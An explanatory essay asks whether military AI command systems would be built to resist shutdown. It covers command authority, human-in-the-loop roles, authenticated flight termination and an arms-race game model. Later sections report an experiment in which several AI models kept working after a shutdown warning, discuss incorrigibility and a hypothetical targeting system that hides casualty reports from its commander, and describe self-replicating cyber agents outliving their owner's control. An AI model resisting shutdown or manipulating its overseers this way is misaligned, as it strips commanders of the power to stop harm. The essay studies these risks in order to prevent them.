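# Would military command systems be built to resist shutdown, or to stay under human control?

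## Military command systems and the question of who can stop them

A military command system is the people, software and communications through which a commander learns what is happening, decides what to do and gives orders. These systems once relied on runners and signal flags and now use satellites and databases. Over the past decade, several countries have added artificial intelligence to sort intelligence, propose targets and, in some cases, aim and fire weapons.

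Writers on AI risk and writers on defence disagree about whether military command systems would be built to resist shutdown. Some expect armed forces to want systems that nobody can switch off, because an enemy would try to. Others expect commanders to accept only machines that obey. Both predictions depend on how military authority works and on what the machines do.

### Command, control and delegation

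The US Department of Defense defines command and control as the authority and direction that a properly designated commander exercises over assigned forces to accomplish a mission. Air University's *Command and Control Terms of Reference* describes command as the lawful authority to assign missions to subordinates, and control as the direction a commander gives to forces by communicating decisions and intent. For example, a general whose radios have failed can no longer exercise much control over the forces but still has the authority to command them.

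Under federal law, the chain of command for American forces on operations runs from the President to the Secretary of Defense and then to the combatant commanders, the four-star officers who conduct operations with forces from several services. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, is outside this chain. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on the control of the US military, the Chairman may transmit the Secretary's orders but has no command authority. Congress set up this arrangement in 1986, after a failed operation in Iran in 1980 and the deployment of Marines to Beirut in 1983. Some observers blamed those failures on confusion over whether the services or the combatant commanders were in charge.

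The Chairman's position shows that being able to deliver an order is different from being entitled to give it, and the same is true of an order to stop a machine. A technician who can cut the power and an enemy who has stolen a password may both be able to halt a system, but that ability gives neither of them authority over it. An authorised stop is an order to halt from someone entitled to give it, and a hostile stop is an attempt by anyone else to halt or disable the system.

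Senior leaders often let operational commanders decide exactly when an assault begins, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022) on command and control. The US Air Force builds its doctrine on the same practice, which it calls "Distributed Control". Under *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-0.1, Command and Control*, the commander gives subordinate commanders authority so that they can run the command process themselves.

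Delegation of this kind comes with limits on the objective, the area, the time and when to fire. Between people, many of these limits go unspoken. A lieutenant whose orders no longer fit the situation can ask the colonel what to do, or infer what the colonel would have wanted. With a machine, somebody has to put the limits into the design or settings beforehand. American policy calls for an autonomous weapon to finish its engagement within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, and otherwise to break off or get further input from an operator, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on autonomous weapons.

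Limits that look clear at launch can become unclear within minutes. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of enemy tanks, which aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover, so the formation the commander approved as a target no longer exists. Whether the drones may now attack the tanks one by one depends on what the commander delegated, and the commander cannot clarify that to a drone without a working link.

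### Software that advises and weapons that fire

A decision-support system gives a person information or recommendations, and the person decides. The most widely used American example is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir developed from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 by labelling drone imagery. *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters report published by Newsmax, describes the present version as a command-and-control platform. It takes in data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports and picks out possible targets, such as vehicles, buildings and weapons stockpiles. Israel's Lavender and Gospel do similar work. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) describes them as AI-powered data-processing systems for targeting.

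Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets. Palantir is describing its own product, however, and the pace of the 2026 war with Iran raises the question of how closely people examined targets before approving them. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited Palantir's Maven system with helping American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). That is about 340 a day, but many staffs work in parallel (Maven had about 50,000 users in January and over 100,000 in September), so we cannot tell from the daily rate how long anyone looked at a given target.

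An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Some are decades old. The US Navy first installed the Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun, in 1980 on the USS Coral Sea. It is a ship's last defence against missiles and aircraft. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), the gun automatically detects, evaluates, tracks and fires at a threat, then assesses whether it has destroyed the target. An older fact sheet, the Department of Defense's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*, also lists ceasing fire as an automatic function. The magazine holds 1,550 rounds and the gun fires 4,500 a minute at aircraft and missiles, so about twenty seconds of continuous fire would empty it.

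Stopping Maven is different from stopping a Phalanx. If a commander orders Maven off, thousands of staff lose the information they were working from, but no gun stops firing, and strikes that someone has already approved may still go ahead. If an officer orders a Phalanx to cease fire, everyone on board can hear whether the gun stops. An advisory system like Maven can also become hard to switch off, however it is programmed, because the headquarters can no longer work at its usual pace without it.

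The distinction between the two kinds of system is becoming somewhat less clear. Scale AI promotes what it calls "agentic warfare", in which AI systems would collect information and also plan and carry out actions in several steps. According to Just Security, it is unclear where such systems would fit in the Pentagon's categories, which classify individual weapons. In future, autonomy may lie in a network that connects sensors, planning software and launchers, no single part of which counts as the autonomous weapon.

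### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on military AI describe a person's role by its position relative to "the loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it, attacking it and checking the result. Suppose a missile is flying towards a warship at about the speed of sound, or about a kilometre every three seconds, and the ship has an automatic gun.

With a person in the loop, the gun's radar detects the missile and the computer recommends firing, but the gun does not fire until an operator approves. If the operator takes six seconds to decide, the missile gets two kilometres closer in that time.

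With a person "on the loop", the gun fires as soon as the computer classes an approaching object as a threat. The operator watches the display and can order it to stop, for instance if the object turns out to be a friendly aircraft. Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz, two American writers on autonomous weapons, use "on the loop" for weapons that would be useless if they had to wait for a human to react. A person supervising such a weapon can stop its future firing, according to Popular Science's *Think Tank Publishes Report On Tanks That Think*, but cannot recall rounds already fired.

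When people are out of the loop, no one can intervene once the crew has switched the gun on. The designers may have provided no way to halt it, or the crew may have abandoned the ship with the gun still running.

All three versions use the same gun and missile but differ in how much control the operator has. With a person in the loop, the weapon fires only if the operator approves. With a person on the loop, it fires unless the operator intervenes. With people out of the loop, the operator's input has no effect.

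The Congressional Research Service uses "out of the loop" more loosely, for any weapon that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Such a weapon may still allow an operator to intervene. The Pentagon's formal definition of an autonomous weapon, which appears in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises, so a weapon can count as autonomous even if someone can stop it. American policy does not require a person in the loop, although Pentagon officials often say it does. Horowitz (2025) sets out to correct this mistake in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

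Whether a weapon has a human in the loop also depends on which steps the loop includes. Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024) uses the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile, as an example. A fighter pilot finds an aircraft on radar, identifies it as hostile and fires the missile, which then flies to a set volume of sky, turns on its own radar, finds the aircraft and calculates how to hit it. The same missile has a human in the loop if the loop includes the decision to fire, but not if it covers only the flight.

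Whether a person must approve each attack or only supervises can also depend on orders and settings. Anduril, an American defence company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", meaning that the drone can carry out the whole mission while a person supervises. But in a 2023 interview cited by Just Security, the company's chief executive said that the operator makes the final decision on whether to engage, which puts the operator "in the loop". A military that owns such a drone could switch the operator between these roles without buying new hardware. Russia's V2U, a loitering munition that circles until it finds a target, can reportedly go further and complete an attack without any operator control, though this account is based on Ukrainian intelligence.

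These complications have led some writers to abandon the idea of the loop. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, argues that the idea helped with simpler, linear systems but is no longer useful for complex ones. DiNapoli thinks it is comforting because having a person in or on the loop seems to guarantee that someone will be accountable. According to the Future of Life Institute, a 2015 Human Rights Watch report addressed the same weakness by counting as fully autonomous even those weapons whose human supervision is so limited that people are "effectively" out of the loop. An operator with a working halt button but only two seconds to understand the screen might fit that description.

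### Three possible answers

The question is whether armed forces would design AI command systems, and the weapons they control, to keep operating when people with the authority to stop them order them to. Heather Roff, a researcher on autonomous weapons, dismisses the idea that a military aircraft would spontaneously decide to go to war. She told the Future of Life Institute that people will always decide to use these systems. Her point doesn't address what happens when those people later want a system to stop.

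Enemies also want to stop these systems. Chinese strategists write of "systems confrontation", in which a side can win by paralysing the other's command networks and logistics without annihilating its forces. Russian doctrine has a similar aim, called "disorganization". Any serious military will try to make its systems withstand such attacks, but that is different from making them ignore its own commanders.

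Armed forces may build command systems that nobody can stop, including their own commanders. They may build systems that their commanders can stop whatever the enemy does. Or they may intend the systems to be stoppable but find that they can't stop them in practice, because the communications link is down, the operator notices the problem too late, or the staff are afraid to switch off a system they depend on.

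Whether a weapon is designed to resist shutdown is a question about intention. A requirement that it ignore recall orders would be evidence that someone wanted an unstoppable weapon, while a software fault that made it miss one would not, though the weapon would be just as dangerous at that moment. The Pentagon recognises that control can fail unintentionally. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that the department's policy on autonomous weapons lists human error, malfunction and lost communications among the causes of failure. In 2020 the department also adopted "governability" as one of its ethical principles for AI. Mishra and colleagues explain that this principle requires developers to build in ways of deactivating a system, but adopting it does not establish that anyone has that control.

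An American audit from October 2026 suggests that Pentagon AI projects do not always follow such principles. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, surveyed ten officials who were building ten AI weapons and tools for the Pentagon. A 2021 memo encourages monitoring after deployment, and any decision to stop a misbehaving system depends on that monitoring. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects once in use, and four said that their projects' requirements did not align with the memo's tenets. The sample was small, with ten projects out of more than 300, and some were at an early stage. An official who does not know about monitoring may also have a colleague who has planned it.

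## Withstanding attack compared with refusing to be switched off

A military that expects enemy interference has to decide which stop orders its machines should ignore. Ignoring the enemy's stop orders is part of resilience, the ability to keep working through attack and damage. Shutdown refusal means that a system receives an authorised stop order, recognises it as authorised and carries on anyway. The two can look identical from the outside. If a drone flies on after a radio message ordering it to land, it is being resilient if the enemy sent the message, and refusing shutdown if its own commander sent it and the drone recognised it as authorised.

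The word "recognises" matters because a commander's genuine order can fail to stop a drone without the drone refusing it. A hill may block the signal, or the drone's software may wrongly class the order as a forgery. Those failures call for a better radio or a better check on orders, whereas fixing a refusal means changing what the drone does with orders it has accepted as genuine.

American policy calls for weapons that resist attack but that their operators can still switch off. The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designers to include cybersecurity and anti-tamper mechanisms suited to the harm that "unauthorized parties" could do by interfering, and to give trained operators clear procedures for deactivating the weapon's functions. It therefore treats an attempt to stop a weapon differently depending on who makes it. Its definition of failure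 covers jamming, false signals and cyber-attack, as did the 2012 version, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

AI safety researchers make a similar distinction. They call a system corrigible if it lets its overseers correct it or shut it down. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, distinguishes corrigible agents, which defer to their legitimate principals (the people or organisations they work for), from submissive ones, which follow anyone's instructions, including malicious ones. A submissive weapon would be of little use in a war because the enemy could order it to stop.

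Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, defines the problem as designing agents that shut down on request in specified circumstances, don't try to prevent such requests in those circumstances, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. This definition also doesn't treat every refusal as a fault. An armed force could use it and make the sender's authority one of the specified circumstances.

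Under the formal definition in *Human Control* (2023), an agent that follows shutdown instructions must obey the order and must not inappropriately influence the person's decision to disengage it. A targeting system might halt promptly every time a commander pressed the shutdown button, yet leave reports of civilian casualties off the commander's screen. It would pass any test of the button, but the commander would press it less often than the facts warranted.

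### The four combinations

A system's response to its commander and its response to an enemy can vary separately, which gives four combinations.

| | Halts when its commander orders it to | Carries on when its commander orders it to halt |
|---|---|---|
| **Keeps working when an enemy tries to stop it** | Resilient and controllable: a test missile that accepts only encrypted self-destruct commands | Resilient and refusing: a hypothetical drone that discards every halt order, whoever sends it |
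| **Halts when an enemy tries to stop it** | Controllable but fragile: a Global Hawk drone that obeyed a signal from the wrong test range in 1999 | Fragile and refusing: a hypothetical drone that ignores its commander's halt order but crashes when an enemy jams its navigation |

The Global Hawk is an imperfect example because the people who sent the signal were American and meant no harm. But the drone's receiver could not distinguish their signal from one sent by its own controllers, and the same would have been true if an enemy had sent it.

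The drone that crashes under jamming shows that refusing shutdown and withstanding attack are separate properties. Discarding all halt orders protects a weapon only against forged ones. An enemy can still shoot it down, jam its navigation or break into its software. Anyone who proposes a weapon that ignores halt orders as a defence against interference therefore has to explain why forged orders are the main danger, and why checking who sent them would not be enough.

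### How engineers keep a system working under attack

Most protections against attack preserve the owner's ability to stop the system, and several make it more reliable. Protections weaken that ability when they block all messages or increase the number of things someone has to shut down.

Redundancy means fitting spares, such as a second radio or a backup computer. Engineers can also duplicate the equipment for the stop command. The FAA's *Command control system requirements* (2008), American rules for civil rocket launches, calls for independent transmitters that switch over automatically when one shows signs of failing, and for antennas that provide at least two command signals to the rocket whichever way it is pointing. Redundancy causes trouble when a backup computer can't distinguish a main computer that an operator has halted from one that has broken, because the backup then takes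 over and the mission continues. To prevent this, designers have to send the stop command to every copy, or store it somewhere the backup must check before it starts.

Jamming drowns a radio signal in noise. The usual defences are more transmitter power, antennas that receive from only one direction, and signals that hop between frequencies or spread across many of them. These defences help a commander's stop order get through, like any other message. A designer can also defeat jamming by doing without the radio link. For example, a drone can navigate by camera and switch off its receiver after launch, but the commander then cannot call it back.

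Tamper protection is for equipment that is no longer in its owner's possession. Huber and Scott list foreign sales, accidental loss and capture in battle as the ways in which military technology can be compromised, in *The Role and Nature of Anti-Tamper Techniques in U.S. Defense Acquisition*. A typical measure is a chip that erases its secrets when somebody opens the casing. This can protect the owner's ability to shut down its drones, since a captor who extracted one drone's keys might be able to forge orders to others. But a hard landing may also trigger the erasure. The drone then can't verify its commander's orders, so the owner's control depends on whether the designers made a drone without keys halt or continue.

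Spreading a command system across many computers, or nodes, prevents an enemy from halting it by destroying one headquarters. Of all these measures, it probably also does the most to weaken the owner's ability to halt the system, because the order has to reach every node. Suppose a network has 20 nodes, and each has a 99% chance of receiving a halt order, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 receive it is 0.99^20, or about 82%, so nearly one time in five at least one node would keep running.

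Repeating the order helps if the failures are random, but less if a node is next to a jammer. The owner could instead make each node renew its permission to act every few minutes and halt if no renewal arrives. An enemy could then halt nodes by jamming the renewals. Some test ranges accept a similar risk by using an optional circuit that ends a missile's flight when the ground signal is lost.

Engineers can also let the machine decide when to stop. NASA's *Considerations for Using Autonomous Flight Termination Software in Crewed Launch Vehicles* (2024) describes rockets that use onboard data and programmed rules, instead of staff and equipment on the ground, to decide whether to end their own flight. If such a rocket has no command receiver, nobody can send it a forged command, but an officer who sees a danger that the programmers didn't foresee can't send it a genuine one either. This makes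 the rocket hard to stop from outside, although its designers removed the outside command to make stopping it more reliable.

### Checking who sent the order

Message authentication checks that an order comes from a sender entitled to give it. American test ranges learned the value of a strong check from two accidents with flight termination systems, which let a safety officer end the flight of a missile or drone heading somewhere dangerous.

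On 29 March 1999 a Global Hawk, a $45 million high-altitude reconnaissance drone, was on a test flight from Edwards Air Force Base in California while a team at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada tested a termination transmitter for flights the following month. Flight International reported that the two bases were in separate training areas and did not coordinate their frequencies day to day, and that the drone's altitude made it more likely to pick up distant signals. The drone picked up the test signal and, according to Time's *The Pentagon Capers*, shut down its engine, erased its classified data, set its flaps for a spiral and hit the desert. NASA's *Inadvertent activation of a flight termination system (FTS)* (1999) records that the aircraft had been working normally and that nobody was hurt. NASA's *Inadvertent Activation of a Flight Termination System on an Army Owned Missile* (2001)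 records that in November 2001 an unintended destruct command ended an Army missile's flight about 55 seconds after launch.

The Range Commanders Council coordinates American test ranges, and its *Enhanced Flight Termination System Study* (2002) explains how the older equipment worked. The receiver responded to a sequence of radio tones and stayed locked on to the strongest signal. Ranges relied on powerful transmitters, so that any intruder would have to overpower them. That protection works only while the range is transmitting. No termination transmitter at Edwards was on during the Global Hawk's flight, so no signal from the drone's own range competed with the one from Nellis. The FAA's launch rules address this weakness by requiring that, when a range switches between transmitters, the gap be too short for an unauthorised transmitter to capture the receiver.

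The National Security Agency, which is responsible for American government codes, reviewed the ranges' equipment for the study. It judged the more secure version adequate for the near future if crews followed the published operating rules exactly, but it found those rules too cumbersome for practical use. It recommended a new system that relied more on cryptography and less on procedure.

The council's proposed replacement puts each command in an encrypted 64-bit message. The message also identifies the range, the transmitter and the vehicle, so a command meant for one drone should have no effect on another. It includes a counter, which a receiver can track to reject replayed recordings of old commands. The design target was a chance of less than one in a trillion that a receiver would wrongly accept a command, so the council asked for at least 40 bits of checking data. A random guess would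 then have to match one of about 1.1 trillion possible values.

Owners could still stop their weapons after the change. Tow and Arce (2008) report in *Enhanced Flight Termination System (EFTS)* that a test team used the new receiver to end the flight of an AMRAAM air-to-air missile. Tow (2011), in *Advanced Command Destruct System (ACDS) Enhanced Flight Termination System (EFTS)*, counts about 80 operations without a system failure, half on the ground and half in flight. Tow managed the project, so the count is not independent, and 80 operations without a failure can't rule out a true failure rate of nearly 4% (at 95% confidence). Conditions on the test ranges were also easier than on a battlefield, and the council's design guidelines did not require resistance to deliberate jamming. Still, the tests are good evidence that a weapon can reject strangers' commands and respond to its owner's.

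With the new system, someone had to generate, deliver, store and load encryption keys, which most ranges had never had to manage before. If the ground station and the missile hold different keys, the missile will reject a genuine order to stop.

### What a stricter check costs

A check on shutdown orders can accept a forged order, which causes a false stop, or reject a genuine one, which causes a missed stop. Making the check stricter usually reduces false stops but increases missed ones.

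In a hypothetical example, a weapon receives 100 stop messages, 90 forged and 10 genuine. A weak check accepts 10% of the forgeries and rejects 1% of the genuine orders. A strict check accepts 0.1% of the forgeries but rejects 10% of the genuine orders. A third policy is to ignore every message.

| Policy | False stops | Missed stops |
|---|---|---|
| Weak check | 9 | 0.1 |
| Strict check | 0.09 | 1 |
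| Ignore every message | 0 | 10 |

The fractions are averages: 0.09 false stops per 100 messages means nine in every 10,000.

Which policy is best depends on the harm that each mistake does. Let F be the cost of one false stop and M the cost of one missed stop. The strict check costs 0.09F + M on average, and ignoring everything costs 10M. Ignoring everything is therefore cheaper when:

10M < 0.09F + M

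Subtracting M from both sides gives 9M < 0.09F, and dividing by 0.09 gives F > 100M. Compared with the strict check, ignoring every message avoids 0.09 false stops but misses nine more genuine orders, so it is better only if a false stop does more than 100 times as much harm as a missed order.

The weak check is better than the strict one when a missed stop does more than 9.9 times as much harm as a false one, because its total loss, 9F + 0.1M, is then lower. That could be true of a surveillance drone near an airport, where a false stop means an unplanned landing and a missed one could cause a collision. The strict check has the lowest loss of the three policies across the wide range in between.

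For most weapons, it is hard to believe that a false stop would do 100 times as much harm as a missed one, because a false stop loses one weapon for a while and a missed stop may kill people whom the commander was trying to spare. The most likely exception is a nuclear deterrent, where a single forged command might disarm a country. According to Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*, Strategic Air Command, which ran America's nuclear missiles, refused for this reason to fit operational missiles with remote destruct equipment. Frankel (1990) argued in *Aborting unauthorized launches of nuclear-armed ballistic missiles through postlaunch destruction* that designers could secure such a system against an enemy.

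The threshold of 100 is the number of genuine stops that the strict check accepts divided by the number of forgeries it accepts, so an enemy can lower it by sending more forgeries. With 9,000 forgeries instead of 90, the strict check would accept nine. The threshold would fall to 1, and ignoring every message would become a reasonable policy for many weapons. A better check would raise the threshold. If the receiver accepted only one forgery in a trillion, as the Range Commanders Council proposed, and still rejected 10% of genuine orders, the threshold would be 100 billion with 90 forgeries and a billion with 9,000. This is the best argument for using cryptography rather than ignoring every message, though it assumes that the enemy has to guess and hasn't stolen a key.

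The example probably exaggerates how many genuine orders a strict check must reject. If radio noise causes the 10% of rejections, and each attempt fails independently, a commander who sends the order three times will fail only one time in 1,000. Repetition won't help if the cause is a wrong key. Good engineering can also reduce both errors at once. The FAA rules require the ground system that sends the stop command to have a predicted reliability of 99.9%, and a chance of less than one in ten million of sending an unwanted one during a flight. Both figures were still in the regulation in February 2026, according to CustomsMobile, which republishes federal rules. The figures apply to civil rockets, which fly from prepared sites and are not under fire, so a weapon in battle would have difficulty matching them.

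### Captured codes, rival commanders and insiders

A cryptographic check can confirm only that the sender holds a valid key, so a sender who is captive, disloyal or no longer in the job could still pass it.

Suppose an enemy captures a brigade commander and forces her to order her drones to land. The order is hostile, but it will pass any check because her codes are genuine. In the worked example, a captured key would get all 90 forgeries past the strict check. Ignoring every message would then do less harm than relying on the check if a false stop did more than a tenth as much harm as missing a genuine one.

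Armies can limit the damage when a commander is captured by using keys that expire after a few hours, or a duress code that appears to work but warns headquarters. A superior can also cancel the captured commander's keys. After that, a drone that ignores her order is resilient, because she is no longer entitled to give it. It would be different if the drone's software concluded from her location or choice of words that she was a prisoner, and disregarded her. The software might be right, but a machine that may decide for itself when its commander's authority has lapsed could ignore any order on those grounds, and people outside would struggle to tell a sound judgement from refusal. Resilience can be distinguished from refusal only if people decide who is entitled to give orders, either directly or through a rule they set beforehand.

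An army can also demand less proof for an order to stop than for an order to attack. For example, it could require two valid keys to start a weapon but only one to halt it. If the captors force the commander to halt her drones, the brigade loses their use for a time, but if they force her to order an attack, the drones may kill her own soldiers.

Rival commanders are harder to deal with. During a coup, one general might order a missile battery to stand down while another orders it to keep firing, each claiming to be the lawful superior. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* discusses this kind of conflict as the "multi-principal alignment problem" and argues that technical work alone can't resolve it, because someone has to choose whose interests come first. In normal times, the chain of command determines whose orders take priority. An American combatant commander who receives conflicting orders from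 the President and the Secretary of Defense knows which to follow. But the chain of command can't settle a dispute over who is President, and software that checks keys would obey whoever had them.

Designers could make the battery halt if either claimant orders it to and resume only when both agree. Neither faction could then use the battery against the other, but each would have a veto over the country's defence, and a foreign enemy might take advantage while the battery was halted. Whatever rule the designers choose, a battery that follows it is not refusing to stop, even if the general who loses under the rule says it is.

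Insider attackers misuse valid access. A technician could halt an air-defence system minutes before a raid. Requiring two people to approve each stop would make that harder, but it would also slow down legitimate stops. The technician could also alter the software to discard later halt orders, which is worse for the commander, who might not find out until a stop failed. Frequent testing is the obvious defence. The FAA rules require a test of the whole command path before each launch, as close to the flight as practicable.

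The crew at Nellis were Air Force insiders who meant no harm, but the genuine command they sent reached the wrong aircraft. Identifying the vehicle in each message prevents this kind of accident, but it doesn't stop an insider intent on sabotage, who can enter whatever vehicle number is needed. Another case is a software supplier that can disable its product remotely, since it can halt a system from outside the chain of command.

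### Refusing to act and refusing to stop

An AI system that refuses an order to attack and one that refuses an order to cease fire are both disobedient, but the consequences are very different. If a drone refuses to bomb a building, the commander can still send another drone or reconsider. If it refuses to stop bombing, people may die before anyone finds another way to halt it.

A system could therefore follow a rule that lets it decline some orders to attack but never an authorised order to stop. The rule is not contradictory, and soldiers are bound by a similar one. The law expects them to refuse a plainly criminal order to shoot, but this does not entitle them to keep shooting after a ceasefire. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, however, designing agents that defer to legitimate authority and also keep ethical limits against misuse is an unsolved problem. Part of the difficulty may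 be that software trained to weigh the merits of orders to attack could start to weigh the merits of orders to stop.

Inaction can also be deadly, since a warship's crew may die if the ship's automatic gun does not fire at an incoming missile. The Department of Defense directive allows for this by saying that minimising failures does not mean "never engaging targets". A commander might well reject a weapon that refuses too many orders to act, even if its refusals look safe to an outsider.

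Halting can also cause harm, as the Global Hawk's loss showed. An aircraft that cut its engine over a city could do more damage than one that flew on. So designers have to specify whether a weapon told to stop should cease fire, hold its position, return to base, land or destroy itself. The directive's definition of an operator-supervised weapon requires that the operator be able to end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, and a drone can end an engagement and still fly home.

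A weapon that disobeys an order is refusing to stop if it keeps using force afterward, however the order is worded. "Stop holding your fire" is an order to attack, so a weapon that disobeys it stays silent. A weapon that disobeys "Continue until the ammunition runs out" stops shooting, even though that order doesn't tell it to attack anyone new. By this test, a ship's gun that keeps firing after the captain orders it to cease is refusing to stop, even when it is shooting at a real missile. The gun's software may have better radar data, but the captain may have just learned that a supposed missile is an airliner.

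Software may also ignore a stop command even if nobody asked for a product that can't be stopped. Thorstad reviews an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen AI models a list of math problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would run a script to shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it answered later problems anyway. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, did so between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over any other instruction reduced its rate to 2%.

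Thorstad doubts that this tells us much about catastrophes, because the evidence comes from a single study of one harmless task and most of the stubborn resistance came from one model. Researchers at Google DeepMind later removed the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply, or by giving the reason for the shutdown. This suggests that confusion about which instruction took priority caused much of the behaviour. That is only partly reassuring for a military buyer, because a weapon's software may also have one instruction to finish its mission and another to halt, and an officer in a hurry won't always explain which comes first. A 2% rate of resistance would also be worrying in a weapon.

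One precaution is a shutdown mechanism that works without the software's cooperation. Some AI researchers have proposed machines that obey because they are uncertain about their owners' aims and treat orders as evidence of those aims. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), which examines a formal version of this idea, finds that such a machine may not obey a shutdown command if its model of the owner's aims is faulty. A faulty model is also one of the likelier reasons an owner would want to shut the machine down. The paper describes a shutdown button as a safeguard for when all other assurances have failed.

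Test ranges have long had such a button. In the typical arrangement described by the Range Commanders Council, the termination receiver signals a safety device, which sets off an explosive charge without involving the missile's flight computer. On some drones, the receiver instead signals the flight controls to begin a programmed landing. This saves the drone but works only if the flight controls are working. A command network spread over hundreds of launchers has no single receiver that could be wired this way. The nearest equivalent would be a switch at each launcher that cuts the firing circuit regardless of the software's commands, but somebody would still have to reach every switch.

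## The argument that militaries would build systems nobody can stop

A switch at each launcher helps only if the armed force that owns the launchers wants one. Some writers on AI risk expect rivalry and enemy interference to push armed forces the other way. In premises, the argument is:

1. Enemies will try to disable a military command system.
2. The system must therefore resist being disabled.
3. A system that resists everyone also resists its owner.
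4. Rivalry punishes any country that keeps a human brake on its systems.

On this argument, a country would have to build systems nobody can stop, or lose to a rival that did. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) makes this argument from rivalry at length. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) also warns of weapons that resist their operators, but for a reason that doesn't depend on rivalry.

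### From resisting the enemy to resisting the owner

Enemies will almost certainly try to disable command systems, since this is a goal of both Chinese and Russian doctrine. But an enemy who breaks into a system may prefer to use it rather than disable it. Hendrycks and colleagues note that cyberattacks could do more damage if attackers used them to hijack AI weapons. An army under attack from its own drones has to stop them quickly, through some route the hijacker doesn't control. Enemy interference is thus a reason both to have an off switch and to protect it.

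Whether a system must resist being disabled depends on how much its loss would matter. An army with 1,000 cheap drones might rather lose 200 of them than pay to harden them all. A headquarters network is harder to replace, so the premise that it must resist being disabled is more convincing. But this resilience can also help the commander. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (2019) counts resiliency as one aspect of human control, along with users' ability to explore and adjust what a system does. That seems right, because nobody can direct a network that has collapsed.

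The threat of attack gives militaries a good reason to build systems that resist anyone without authority over them, which their owners could still stop, but no reason to build systems that resist their owners too. The argument that a system which resists everyone also resists its owner works only if "everyone" first means people without authority and then includes the owner. Test ranges already use receivers designed to reject strangers' commands and accept the owner's.

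A commander also gains nothing in battle from a weapon that disobeys. A commander might order a weapon to stop because a ceasefire has begun or because a supposed enemy convoy turns out to be carrying refugees. A weapon that ignores the order does the harm the commander is trying to prevent, and the rest of the time it performs no better than an obedient one. Threats that nobody can withdraw, like the doomsday machine of nuclear strategy, may be an exception, but they are designed that way to deter an enemy, not to protect against interference.

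Designers can build the commander's authority into a system. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) argues that having a person somewhere in the chain is not enough, and lists four properties a system should have. Authorised staff should be able to reject its output without disrupting their work, and to see which model, data and rules produced it. Ambiguous or serious cases should go automatically to a higher level of review, and the output should not be able to trigger the use of force by itself. None of these properties makes a system easier for an enemy to disable. The last would rule out a ship's automatic gun, however, so the list suits decision-support systems better than last-ditch defences.

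The premise is closest to being true of software that spreads. MINT Lab's *AI in War and by the Military* summarises work by Dubber and Lazar (2025) on military AI cyber agents, autonomous systems that plan and carry out cyber operations from start to finish. These agents use self-replication, distributed computing and redundant data, so other copies survive if an enemy or the owner deletes one. The owner could give every copy an expiry date or a way to receive a halt order, but would have to do so before release and make sure that each new copy kept it. An owner who failed to do this could lose control of the agents without intending to make them unstoppable.

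### Whether rivalry punishes a human brake

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI will speed up combat until people can no longer assess the battlefield in time, and that armed forces will then have to hand decisions to machines. In their fictional example, military leaders insist for years on keeping a human in the loop. They would prefer every country to automate less, but they don't trust their adversaries to hold back, so they gradually phase out human control. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) goes further and describes a race in which only those willing to undermine safety remain.

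Hendrycks and colleagues also explain why sensible leaders might accept a terrible risk. Suppose that giving weapons more autonomy carries a 10% chance of losing control of superhuman AI, and that refraining carries a 99% chance of losing a war. Leaders who see defeat as the end of their country may take the 10% risk.

We can extend their example to two evenly matched countries, A and B, which each choose whether to automate. Each country that automates has a 10% chance of losing control, independently of the other, and any loss of control destroys both. If only one automates and keeps control, the other loses the war 99% of the time. If both make the same choice and nobody loses control, each has a 50% chance of defeat. A's chance of ruin, whether through defeat or loss of control, is then:

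| | B refrains | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 50% | 99.1% |
| **A automates** | 10.9% | 59.5% |

The chance that at least one country loses control is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. A loses the war in half of the remaining 81% of cases, which adds 40.5%, for a total of 59.5%.

Each country is safer if it automates, whatever the other does. So both automate, and each faces a 59.5% chance of ruin instead of the 50% it would have faced if neither had. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Automating would still be the safer choice for each country if a country that automated alone won 60% of the time instead of 99%.

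The result is more sensitive to how bad leaders think a loss of control would be compared with defeat. In the table, the two are equally bad. If loss of control is instead *k* times as bad as defeat and B automates, A's expected loss is 0.1*k* + 0.891 if it refrains and 0.19*k* + 0.405 if it automates. These are equal when *k* is 5.4. Above that, A does better to refrain whatever B does, so the dilemma disappears. Leaders who thought human extinction ten times as bad as losing a war would therefore have no reason to join this race, even if their rival had joined.

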